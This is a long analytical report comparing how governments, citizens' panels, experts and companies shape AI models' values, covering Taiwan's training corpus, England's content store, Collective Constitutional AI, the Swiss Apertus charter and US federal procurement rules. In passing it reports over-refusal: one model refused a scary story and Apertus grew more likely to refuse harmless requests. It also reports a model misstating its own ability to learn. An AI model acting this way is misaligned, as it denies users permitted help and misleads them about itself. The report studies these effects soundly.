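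The ministry expects the corpus to affect more than models' vocabulary. It said in a 2026 release that newsletters on Taiwan's history would add to models' understanding of "Taiwan's historical perspectives", and that a newsletter on research ethics would help them "make judgments and respond appropriately to ethical issues" (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2026). Su and Chi likewise report in *Taiwan Unveils National AI Dataset in Push for Technological Autonomy* that the government wants AI to reflect the country's "languages, culture and values". A dictionary of Hakka terms can serve that aim without much dispute, but texts on Taiwan's past are harder to choose because Taiwanese people disagree about their own history, and the word "perspectives" leaves open how many of their views an agency will include.

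### The licence and the users

An agency can choose between two licences. The general open-data licence lets anyone use the text for any purpose, and the agency cannot revoke it. The Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus License allows use only for training AI, but developers can do what they like with the resulting model, within limits. They must name the dataset, its provider and its year, and label the model's output as AI-generated. They must also keep that output from closely resembling the original text or damaging its market.

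Developers apply for an account and explain their project, their model, the computers they will use and the kind of text they need. Foreign companies can apply too. In its access rules, the ministry promises a decision within seven working days in most cases and gives priority to applicants who have contributed text. If the ministry finds a use unlawful or "improper", a word that leaves officials some discretion, it can cut off access and require the developer to stop using what it has downloaded. But no rule requires a model to give a particular answer about Taiwan, and developers can download the dictionaries without the policy papers.

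By late January, about 20 organisations had applied to use the corpus, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. By the end of August, 59 had applied, including the computer maker ASUS, according to SETN's *資服等業者申請使用主權AI訓練語料庫 數發部擴增民間內容* (2026). At a ministry event in December, a developer community called Twinkle AI described training a small language model on the corpus. One company had used local text for a customer-service chatbot in finance, and another for a model that it adapts to law, cybersecurity and finance.

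The ministry seems to expect small projects. In its sample application, a fictional official wants to turn Meta's Llama 3 8B into a model for Taiwanese, using a consumer graphics card and two dictionaries. The dictionaries are of Mandarin, a different language, so they would not teach the model much Taiwanese. The choice of Llama is more realistic, because a small team will usually add national text to a foreign model. That model's existing views come from text that nobody in Taiwan chose.

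None of these users makes any of the two or three models that worried Chien. The ministry says it will work with developers abroad, but the corpus will not affect the chatbots most Taiwanese people use until one of those developers trains on it.

### England's content store

The British government announced a similar project for English schools on 28 August 2024. According to the UK government's *Teachers to get more trustworthy AI tech*, £3 million of the £4 million budget was for a "content store" of curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil assessments. The other £1 million was for companies that used the material to build marking and feedback tools. Ministers wanted to reduce teachers' workload. Cumiskey reported in *£3m government AI ‘content store’ to help teachers plan lessons* that teachers at earlier government events had found standard AI tools unfit for schools.

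The store holds text from the Department for Education, the schools inspectorate Ofsted and the Standards and Testing Agency, which runs national tests. It also includes material from the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that reviews evidence on teaching, and from Oak National Academy, a public body that produces lessons. The Department for Education's *Licensing* (2026) explains that most of this text carries the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt it, even for profit, if they acknowledge the source. A company can therefore train a product on a curriculum that ministers issued to direct teachers, then sell the product to schools.

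The department has also offered developers its own interpretation of the guidance. It promised companies seeking part of the £1 million a structured version of the curriculum requirements and "quality assured" system prompts based on recommendations such as the Endowment Foundation's. System prompts are standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request, so they are written rules rather than training data. The winners had to use the store in their tools, so the department used grant money to spread its text as well as making it available.

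### What rose from 67 to 92 percent

Ministers defended the project by saying that giving a model this kind of content could raise its accuracy from 67 to 92 percent. The figures came from tests by Faculty, an AI company that had built a trial marking tool for the department. The UK government's *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024) describes the work.

The tool marked writing by pupils in Year 4 (ages eight to nine). A teacher pasted in a pupil's work, and the tool highlighted mistakes in spelling, punctuation and grammar, suggested corrections, and gave the school year in which the national curriculum covers each point. It then drafted feedback and worksheets. Faculty measured progress by running successive versions on a set of test sentences and recording the percentage of errors each one found. That percentage is probably the "accuracy" in the announcement.

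If so, the claim is narrower than it sounded. Whether a comma is missing has a correct answer, and a tool that finds more missing commas may be no better at explaining the British Empire. Official text was also not the only change between versions. Faculty combined a rule-based checker with GPT models and improved both. Its later experiments centred on prompt engineering, adjusting the instructions and reference material that a model receives with each request. Ministers spoke of companies training their tools on the content, but these experiments are weak evidence about training.

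Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for 'content store'* reported that Faculty later won the £3 million contract to build the store. Faculty had also seconded an employee to the office of Peter Kyle, the minister whose department paid for the store. Faculty had relevant experience, and the department published its technical report for others to check. Still, Faculty stood to gain from the project it had produced the evidence for, and an independent test on several subjects would have been more convincing.

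By July 2026 the store was in public beta, a trial version open to everyone. According to the Department for Education's *Advanced Support Programme* (2026), the department was giving five organisations extra technical help from June to December, partly to learn how the store could best support new products. Their projects could not include AI tutors or chatbots that talk to pupils. A separate government programme is working with eight developers on AI tutoring tools and plans to publish its research material through the same store, so the exclusion does not keep official text out of AI tutors in general.

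### Text inside a finished model

Japan and Singapore have supported models that companies can build on without collecting national text themselves. Taiwan's science council told the Control Yuan that Japan's Fugaku-LLM and Singapore's SEA-LION handle local settings better than the mainly English-language services of multinationals. The Japanese company Fujitsu sells services based on Fugaku-LLM. NCS, a technology company in Singapore, uses SEA-LION to translate compliance documents into other Southeast Asian languages.

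TAIDE plays the same role in Taiwan. The digital ministry gave 60 companies access to computing power in 2024, and 22 of them chose to fine-tune TAIDE. Its makers had already selected the training text, including the 58 public-sector datasets. A company that starts from a finished model may not know that a particular policy paper was in the corpus, and cannot remove the paper's influence as easily as a developer who can delete it before training.

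### Text that agencies write about themselves

Official text tends to present a matter as the responsible agency sees it, even when every sentence is true. Suppose a Taiwanese city plans an incinerator. The city could contribute the environmental impact assessment, a policy white paper and the mayor's report to the city council to the corpus, all of which are on the digital ministry's list. Residents who oppose it would publish their reasons in leaflets, local newspapers and online posts. In October 2026, only 111 of the corpus's 7,161 datasets came from outside government.

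Defenders can answer that a democratic state also publishes criticism of itself. The Control Yuan's report, for example, found that the digital ministry had neglected its duties on data and that the cabinet had failed to supervise it, and compared the government's handling of data to the administrative chaos of the Ming dynasty. Because the report is an official document, it could go into the corpus without anyone's permission. China's draft standard, by contrast, lists harm to the state's image as a risk to screen out. But watchdogs investigate little of what agencies do, and nobody has to include their reports in the corpus.

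The government could also buy a wider range of text. In September 2026 the digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, asked publishers and e-book companies to contribute text for free, and few responded. Lee Po-feng, who chairs Taiwan's Open Culture Foundation, told BusinessNext that everyone would ignore such a request. The foundation had obtained text for a small project by offering a one-off fee, a two-year limit on use and early access to the model. Chang Chung-hsin, who teaches intellectual property law, said the government should set an example by paying. If it paid, the government would probably get novels, magazines and newspapers that disagree with the ministries, but officials would have to choose which newspapers to buy.

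### Governments that change

Lee Jin-sook, who hosted the 2026 forum where speakers called the Gwangju uprising a riot, is an elected lawmaker. A party that shared the speakers' view could win power in South Korea, change the law and fill an official corpus with reports that call the uprising a riot. It would have the same kind of mandate as the parliament that wrote "democratization movement" into law. Models trained under the previous government would keep using the old label until somebody retrained them, so two chatbots in the same school could give different governments' official answers.

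One reply is that voters in a democracy are supposed to be able to change their minds, and that a corpus can grow without losing its older parts. Taiwan's open-data licence helps keep older text available because a later government cannot withdraw permission to use what an earlier one released. But the later government could still take the text off the website, and developers without a copy would then get only the new version.

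Much official text also survives a change of government because the parties do not disagree about it. The Department for Education commissioned Faculty's work under a Conservative government in September 2023, and a Labour government announced the content store less than two months after winning the 2024 election. Neither party had a distinctive position on punctuation, but a store with a large section on recent British history might have been more contentious.

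### What an election authorises

A critic can argue that a mandate to govern does not extend to selecting a model's values. Few voters in Taiwan or Britain chose a party for its views on training data. They voted for a whole programme, and someone who supported a party's tax policy may dislike its account of the nation's past.

Taken strictly, the objection would also stop elected governments from funding museums, archives and dictionaries without a separate vote on each, and few people think those votes are needed. Publishing a corpus is a similar act because developers can use the text, ignore it or outweigh it with other text, so an ordinary mandate seems enough.

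Winning an election is less clearly a sufficient justification once a government goes beyond making text available. A ministry that wrote the model answers to disputed questions, or made its corpus a condition of every public contract, would be using a temporary majority to settle questions the losing side is still entitled to argue about. England's requirement that grant winners use the store is a mild case, since it concerned tools for marking and feedback. The same requirement for a history tutor would need a stronger justification than an election victory.

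Small languages have the strongest case for public supply, but an elected government's mandate is also weakest there. Hakka speakers in Taiwan are a minority and cannot outvote everyone else if the government neglects their language or describes their history badly. Taiwan gives them a council, and the 20 million tokens it supplies may be more useful than billions of tokens on water quality. But the council is part of the central government, and Hakka speakers who disagree with its account of their customs have no separate vote on what it sends to the corpus.

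## The view that citizens, communities and independent experts should decide

Taiwan's government could pay for a Hakka corpus and let Hakka speakers decide what goes into it. People who favour such arrangements accept that the state has money, computers and legal powers that volunteers lack. They object only to ministers choosing the contested parts, because they think values belong to the people who hold them. Ministers are also often parties to the dispute. A city planning an incinerator is badly placed to choose between its own white paper and residents' leaflets, and winning an election does not make it a better judge. The political theorist Amy Gutmann proposed a similar arrangement for schools, dividing authority over teaching among parents, citizens and professional educators.

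Supporters disagree about who should decide instead of the minister. Some want a representative sample of the public, some want the community that a text is about, and others want professionals whom ministers cannot instruct, like the editors of a public broadcaster.

A survey in French-speaking Switzerland gives some support to relying on independent experts. In the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 57 percent of 734 respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 42 percent for Swiss public authorities and 10 percent for technology companies. But when asked who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI, 31 percent chose the Swiss government and only 17 percent chose independent bodies. About one in ten of the people invited replied, so these figures are rough.

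### How votes became training rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write the rules for a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They could not match it by race because they relied on a survey company's demographic data. They invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, since pilots without this filter had produced many junk answers. The filter excluded people who had paid no attention to AI but may still have to deal with it at work.

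Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 each. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that no training rule could meet, such as reporting illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

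Software sorted the participants by their voting patterns and found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement $s$, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group $g$ would agree, and multiplied the results:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

They called this score group-aware consensus. Suppose 95 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 76 percent of all participants support it, enough to win an ordinary referendum, but the statement scores only 0.38. A statement supported by 86 percent of each group scores 0.74.

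The team took statements in order of score, highest first, until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. This put the cut-off at 0.723, slightly above the median score of 0.70. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, ending up with 75 rules. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

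Anthropic applied the rules in training through Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a rule. These choices serve as preference data, so people do not have to rank the answers. Anthropic trained one model with the public's rules and another with its own, keeping everything else the same.

The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The improvement was comparatively large on disability, which the public's rules mentioned and Anthropic's did not. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other declined to give a view.

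Some rules had effects that the voters may not have wanted. One favoured the response that is "least scary", and the model refused to write a scary story. Another favoured responses that show learning from mistakes. The model said it was designed to learn and improve continuously when asked whether it could learn new things, which is not true of a finished model. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these answers may be rare in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its rules, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow a particular principle.

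### What consensus leaves out

Group-aware consensus removes the disagreements that make an item contested. In the American vote, one statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support across both groups to become a rule.

A South Korean vote might treat Gwangju in the same way. A statement that models should call the uprising a democracy movement would fail if one group overwhelmingly supported it but most of the other did not, and so would a statement in favour of "riot". Developers would be left with a rule like the American one about being "as unbiased and objective as possible". The model would apply it using the labels it had learned from its pre-training text, which nobody had voted on.

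The political results were similar. On questions from American opinion surveys, the answers of the public's model were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than those of the other model. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to answer more often. A public vote had produced a model that resembled the public slightly less. Defenders can reply that the participants asked for an impartial assistant and so would not want it to copy their neighbours' opinions. That is a fair reading of the rules, but it means the vote chose restraint on politics without settling any of the political questions.

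*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants chose govern everyone. The score partly addresses this objection, because a large group cannot outvote a smaller one that strongly disagrees. But it protects only minorities that the software detects as a group. Suppose 20 of the 1,002 participants came from one small community, were spread evenly across both groups, and all rejected a statement that 95 percent of everyone else supported. The statement would still score about 0.87 and easily become a rule. Hakka speakers could lose such a vote just as they can lose an election. The researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy, so readers cannot tell from the results whether this happened.

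### Asking people about answers instead of rules

People who agree on a principle may disagree about what it requires, as Huang and colleagues acknowledged. Later projects have therefore shown participants actual answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings.

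OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched people's about 80 percent of the time. The differences clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent is hard to interpret because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings might have matched people's fairly often even under different rules.

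In a follow-up study using the same prompts, OpenAI asked participants to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, so the ratings recorded how much people cared as well as which side they took. The 2023 vote had counted mild and strong preferences equally. Participants in the follow-up could also write their own criteria, but other participants did not see them, so the study could not show whether an unusual concern would have won wider support.

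Rankings also depend on which answers people are shown. If all four answers about Gwangju take the same side, no ranking of them can express the opposite view. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that existing ways of collecting preferences fail to teach models some of the preferences people have. The paper introduced Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture more varied preferences. It does not recommend steering models towards every preference, and treats the ability to represent different views as an intermediate step. Such a dataset can preserve a minority's choices, but somebody still has to decide which choices a chatbot should follow by default.

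A participant might also want one rule for their own chatbot and another for everyone's. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asked 51 people which of two AI constitutions they preferred personally and which they would choose to govern AI for the American population. The second question is closer to the one a public corpus raises, since it asks people to consider those who disagree with them.

None of these participants could discuss the questions with one another, but the Swiss survey led to an assembly whose members could. It met at EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne. Of the 734 survey respondents, 177 volunteered for four days of meetings in November 2025, and the organisers drew 40 by a lottery weighted to balance age, sex, education and political views. People on the political right made up 11.2 percent of the respondents but 6.8 percent of the volunteers, and the lottery raised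 their share only to 8.1 percent. The members spent the first day learning about AI and then drafted 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for human-made work. The EPFL AI Center published these as recommendations, which no authority has to follow. An assembly like this could examine both sides of a dispute over Gwangju, which a person casting 38 quick votes cannot do, but 40 people could not go through a corpus of thousands of datasets.

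### Text by a community and text about it

Indigenous peoples have a different complaint about open data. Governments and researchers gathered much of the existing material about them, often without permission, and an open licence lets strangers profit from it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* argues that the usual standards for open data promote sharing while ignoring differences in power and history.

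In response, *The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sets out four principles. Data should bring collective benefit to the people it concerns, and those people should have authority to control it. Anyone who uses the data has a responsibility to explain how the use supports them, and ethics should guide the work from collection to reuse. The guidance on reuse is the most practical part for training data. Imperial's *Introducing the CARE Principles* explains that a dataset's records should state its provenance, its purpose, and any limits on later use, including limits on consent. A developer who finds a recorded radio interview could then check whether the speaker had agreed to any use beyond the broadcast.

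Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. Its digitised recordings span more than 30 years and contain about 1,000 hours of Māori speech, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. It trains its models only on material that people contributed with full consent and still own. Cleary (2024) reports in *Future-proofing te reo with data science* that Te Hiku's speech-recognition system transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy, better than similar attempts by large international technology companies.

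The broadcaster's licence takes its name from *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship, and bans uses such as surveillance and discrimination. Outside developers who want to connect to the speech system must sign a binding agreement, which also forbids them from using it to build their own Māori corpora. According to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, New Zealand's business ministry funds Papa Reo, a seven-year project in which Te Hiku is building language tools that other small communities can use while keeping control of their data. This is much like what supporters of this view propose, with a ministry funding work that a community controls.

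But a community has to agree on who speaks for it. Someone interviewed by The Spinoff called individual ownership of data a European idea, because knowledge about a family or tribe belongs to many people. If one speaker wanted to sell a recording to an American company and the tribe objected, the sale could go ahead under individual ownership but not under collective ownership. Taiuru, a Māori critic, argues that debates on data sovereignty have usually ignored traditional Māori models of property, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's original one.

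Te Hiku controls recordings that Māori speakers made but not what other people write about Māori, and the case for giving a community that second power is much weaker. Survivors of Gwangju should be able to decide whether a company trains on their recorded testimony. If they could also veto a historian's account of the residents who took up arms, they would be judges in their own case, as the Chinese party is when it screens text about itself. It is also unclear who would count as the community, since the uprising involved bereaved families, residents who stayed at home and conscripts who obeyed orders.

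Community control has drawbacks even for a community's own text. If Māori speakers withhold their recordings, large commercial models may continue to handle the language badly, and Māori people who use those models will be among those harmed. Te Hiku can answer that its own system already works better, but a community without an archive or engineers may have to choose between weak tools and giving up control. If a Hakka group gave up control by releasing its recordings under Taiwan's general open-data licence, it could not withdraw them later.

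### The Swiss AI Charter

Switzerland left the values of Apertus, a publicly funded model, to researchers. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company that contributed to the project, reports that the funding came mainly from the ETH Board, which supervises both universities, and that the computing centre provided more than 10 million processor hours.

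According to the project's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the team wrote the Swiss AI Charter itself, drawing on values such as neutrality, consensus, federalism and respect for cultural diversity. The charter has 11 articles, each with several clauses. The team then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article, and analysed the answers of the 88 percent who passed an attention check. The team reports average agreement of 97.3 percent, excluding neutral answers. With neutral answers included, about 91 percent of responses were favourable.

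Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should give accurate answers and prevent harm, so the high figure is not surprising. Respondents also had to judge each article as a whole, even though some articles contain claims that people might dispute if asked about them separately. Article 7, on collective decisions, calls for neutral information and for "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Someone could approve of the article because they want neutral information and still think that abrupt change is sometimes right, as many residents of Gwangju presumably did in May 1980. The survey also did not show respondents how the model would answer a contested question.

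The charter accounted for only 226 of about four million fine-tuning examples. It had more influence on the preference data. To build that data, the team used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to separate prompts with a factual or technical answer from those whose answer depends on ideology. The team then added prompts from two other datasets to the ideological group, which brought the totals to 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 uncontroversial ones. Several models, including Apertus, wrote answers to the controversial prompts. Qwen3-32B scored each answer from 1 to 9 against the full charter, and the team used these scores to train Apertus towards the answers that fitted the charter better.

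Experts therefore chose the principles, but a model did most of the applying. The model's sorting of prompts matched labels from volunteers at the two universities 73 percent of the time, and pairs of volunteers agreed with each other only 66 percent of the time. If the model mistook a disputed prompt for a factual one, a general-purpose scoring model judged the answers without the charter.

To check the scoring, the team had Qwen3-32B make good answers progressively worse and tested whether the scores fell. This shows that the model can recognise a bad answer, but not whether Swiss citizens share its idea of neutrality on subjects such as Taiwan, since the same model produced the worsened answers and scored them. A panel of Swiss reviewers scoring a few hundred answers on such subjects would have been a better check. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) reports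 that the project was using several models as judges by May 2026. Schlag, who co-leads the project, also said that Apertus learns its behaviour "without direct human feedback" and that the charter reflects the team's current view.

Version 1.5, from July 2026, has a separate training stage for the charter. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that this stage raised the model's score for following the charter by 9.9 points and left most other test results nearly unchanged. Over all the alignment stages together, however, the models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that the first version, which also had the charter, reproduced biases found in large commercial systems.

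Experts have the strongest claim to decide disputes that depend on evidence. Historians can examine whether North Korea took part in the Gwangju uprising, and a minister or a majority vote should not override their findings. Their training gives them less authority over what to call the uprising.

### Who can overrule the result

In the 2023 experiment, the researchers wrote the opening statements, removed other statements and set the cut-off, and nothing obliged Anthropic to use the public's rules in a product. OpenAI reviewed its participants' proposals internally, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they meant. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision, because people who judge single answers cannot see risks such as large-scale political manipulation. But a company that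 can reject any proposal is consulting the public rather than letting the public decide, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a "public feedback" mechanism.

The Swiss team promised in 2025 to open its charter to other institutions and communities. The charter has since become the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). In September 2026 the team arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton, as ICTjournal reported in *L'IA suisse Apertus s'associe à Lumo, l'assistant IA de Proton* (2026). This feedback can help improve the model, but the users who send it are not a sample of the Swiss public, and they are commenting on answers rather than voting on the charter.

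Supporters of elected government can fairly object that voters cannot dismiss 1,002 anonymous participants or a team of professors. One answer is that these groups, like judges, need that protection to be independent. Another is that outsiders can check their work, while ministers often do such work in private. Huang and colleagues published the votes, so anyone can apply a different cut-off and see which rules change. The Apertus team published its charter and the instructions for the model that scored the answers. Publication makes bad choices easier to find, but it doesn't give anyone the power to reverse them.

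Ministers also keep some power over the people they fund. A government that disliked the Apertus Charter could cut the project's budget without changing the charter, and the team would struggle to train its next model without a public supercomputer. Te Hiku is less exposed to such cuts. If the ministry stopped paying for Papa Reo, the work would slow down, but the speakers would still own their recordings.

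## The view that governments should keep out

Some people conclude that governments should have no say in a model's values, because even citizens' assemblies and independent experts usually depend on ministers for money. They worry about the effect on elections. Voters judge a government by what they know of its record, and many of them now ask chatbots about it. If a ministry has influenced a chatbot's answer about whether a housing policy brought rents down, it has also influenced how the person who asked will judge the ministry. An election is then a poor remedy, because the influence affects the voters who would have to correct it.

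This can happen even if the ministry is honest. A minister who believes the policy worked will think the favourable answer is accurate and may see critical text as misinformation.

John Stuart Mill made a similar argument about schools in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that a state in charge of everyone's education would mould people to suit whoever held power, and he would accept state schools only as one experiment competing with many others. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that ideological neutrality in AI has no settled definition, so politicians can abuse any rule that enforces it. They think that diversity among models may be healthy, citing the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that democracy needs open contests between rival views. They would have regulators make companies disclose the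 design choices behind a model's outlook and stop one or two models from dominating the market, neither of which requires an official to decide what a model should tell people about rents.

Although companies can also abuse their influence, supporters of this view consider a biased company less dangerous than a biased state, as long as users have several companies to choose from. A user who distrusts one chatbot can switch to another, while few people can change their government by moving abroad. Companies also lack the state's power to prosecute critics.

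### Values written by companies

If governments keep out, AI companies' own rules determine how their models handle political questions. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 asks Claude to treat such questions much like a civil servant who serves people of every party. Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer an opinion on issues such as abortion. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so even if the answer is unwelcome. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to take an objective point of view by default, describe the significant positions fairly and give more weight to those with good evidence. They should not steer users towards an opinion, but they can argue one side if a user asks.

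Both documents suggest that a model should reject the claim that North Korea was behind the Gwangju uprising, and explain who calls it a "riot" and why. But they cannot list every disputed question, so the model has to work out which parts of a question depend on evidence and which on values.

Models do not always follow such rules. Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported a Washington Post test based on more than two dozen political questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one, according to AInauten's summary of the same title. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers and both sides in the other 57 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on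 political questions*. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers.

The Post limited answers to 30 words, which makes it harder to present two sides. Gemini presented both under the same limit, so the limit does not fully explain GPT-5.5's result. In *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, the university's Ceren Budak asks companies to make their value systems clear so that people know what they are using.

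### What Executive Order 14319 requires

The United States government has tried to correct such leanings through the models it buys. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. The order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, but it sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy.

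The first requirement, "truth-seeking", is that a model answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that the model be a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them. A seller can meet the requirement to be open about such judgements by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or test results.

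In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the principles into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Its version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Sellers show compliance mainly by supplying documents.

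| What the agency requests | When |
|---|---|
| The developer's policy on acceptable use | always |
| A summary of the model, the system or its data | always |
| Tutorials or guides for users | always |
| A way for users to report answers that break the principles | always |
| Steps in training that affect factual accuracy | if the agency needs more |
| System prompts and the kinds of output that filters block | if the agency needs more |
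| Results and methods of bias tests, such as paired political prompts | if the agency needs more |
| Training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy foreign governments | if the agency needs more |

An agency can end the contract if the seller refuses to correct a breach, and the order requires the seller to pay for removing the model. The guidance exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them too. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

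Hickok (2026) objected on the legal website Lawfare that the guidance lets sellers evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. This is a fair complaint from someone who wants agencies to detect bias, but self-evaluation has an advantage for people who fear the agencies, because officials who mostly read a seller's own test results have less opportunity to dictate answers.

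### From draft terms to a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, first proposed stricter terms. Its draft of 6 March 2026 would have forbidden contractors to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). GSA published a revised draft on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

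Sellers still objected to the rule. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told GSA that the standards were vague and that perfect accuracy was impossible because language models produce answers from probabilities, yam News reported. It asked GSA to require commercially reasonable efforts instead. Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

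GSA conceded much of this in the final clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The clause no longer bans partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it prioritises accuracy and objectivity on factual questions. GSA also capped a contractor's liability for removal costs at 25 percent of the affected order.

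But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses, and to suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any change to a model that materially increases bias in its output. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers template wording for enforcing the principles and told them compliance was mandatory.

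The order does not seem to have changed the main commercial models much. The Post ran its test eleven months after Trump signed the order. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots tested, only Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. Companies could still sell agencies a version with different settings, which these tests would have missed.

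### Why critics call a purchase condition value-setting

Taiwan's corpus offers developers extra text that they can ignore. A purchase condition supplies no text, but it gives developers a financial reason to favor certain answers. GSA's clause does not name any text that a company must include or leave out, so it is not curation in the strict sense, and outsiders might never learn what a company had changed to keep a contract.

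The government has a reasonable case for setting conditions on the models it buys. A tax office does not need a chatbot that expresses opinions, and American courts generally let a government choose the messages it pays for. An agency also has to buy some model, and if it sets no conditions, it accepts whatever values the company has chosen.

The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI, and calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". Americans disagree about how far racism is built into their institutions, and researchers dispute parts of the evidence. By treating systemic racism as part of a dogma, the order takes a side on a disputed question while asking sellers to be neutral. A company that wants federal business can work out from the order which answers are risky.

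*'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports a related concern about the final clause. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use the phrase to reject companies over content they had decided to call ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political abuse than the drafts, but that an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor". A later administration with the opposite politics would inherit the same power, including the right to add its own test factors.

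Officials may not need to run the tests to influence what models say. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, Trump called it a radical left, woke company and temporarily ordered agencies to stop using its technology, yam News reported. The Pentagon also listed the company as a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about military uses, not political answers, but other sellers could see what might happen if they displeased the government. If training one model is cheaper than training two, a company might then give everyone the answers that federal buyers prefer.

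### How much competing models differ

Nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI either, and their employees write rules that influence what a large part of the public reads. Users can switch to another company's model, but that helps only if it has a different outlook.

Buyl and colleagues found that many do. They asked 19 models available in 2024 to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. The request did not mention opinions. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

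American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison varies both language and developer, but the team also found differences between regions when it averaged over languages. Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive causes more than Grok did, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. The study did not establish what caused the differences.

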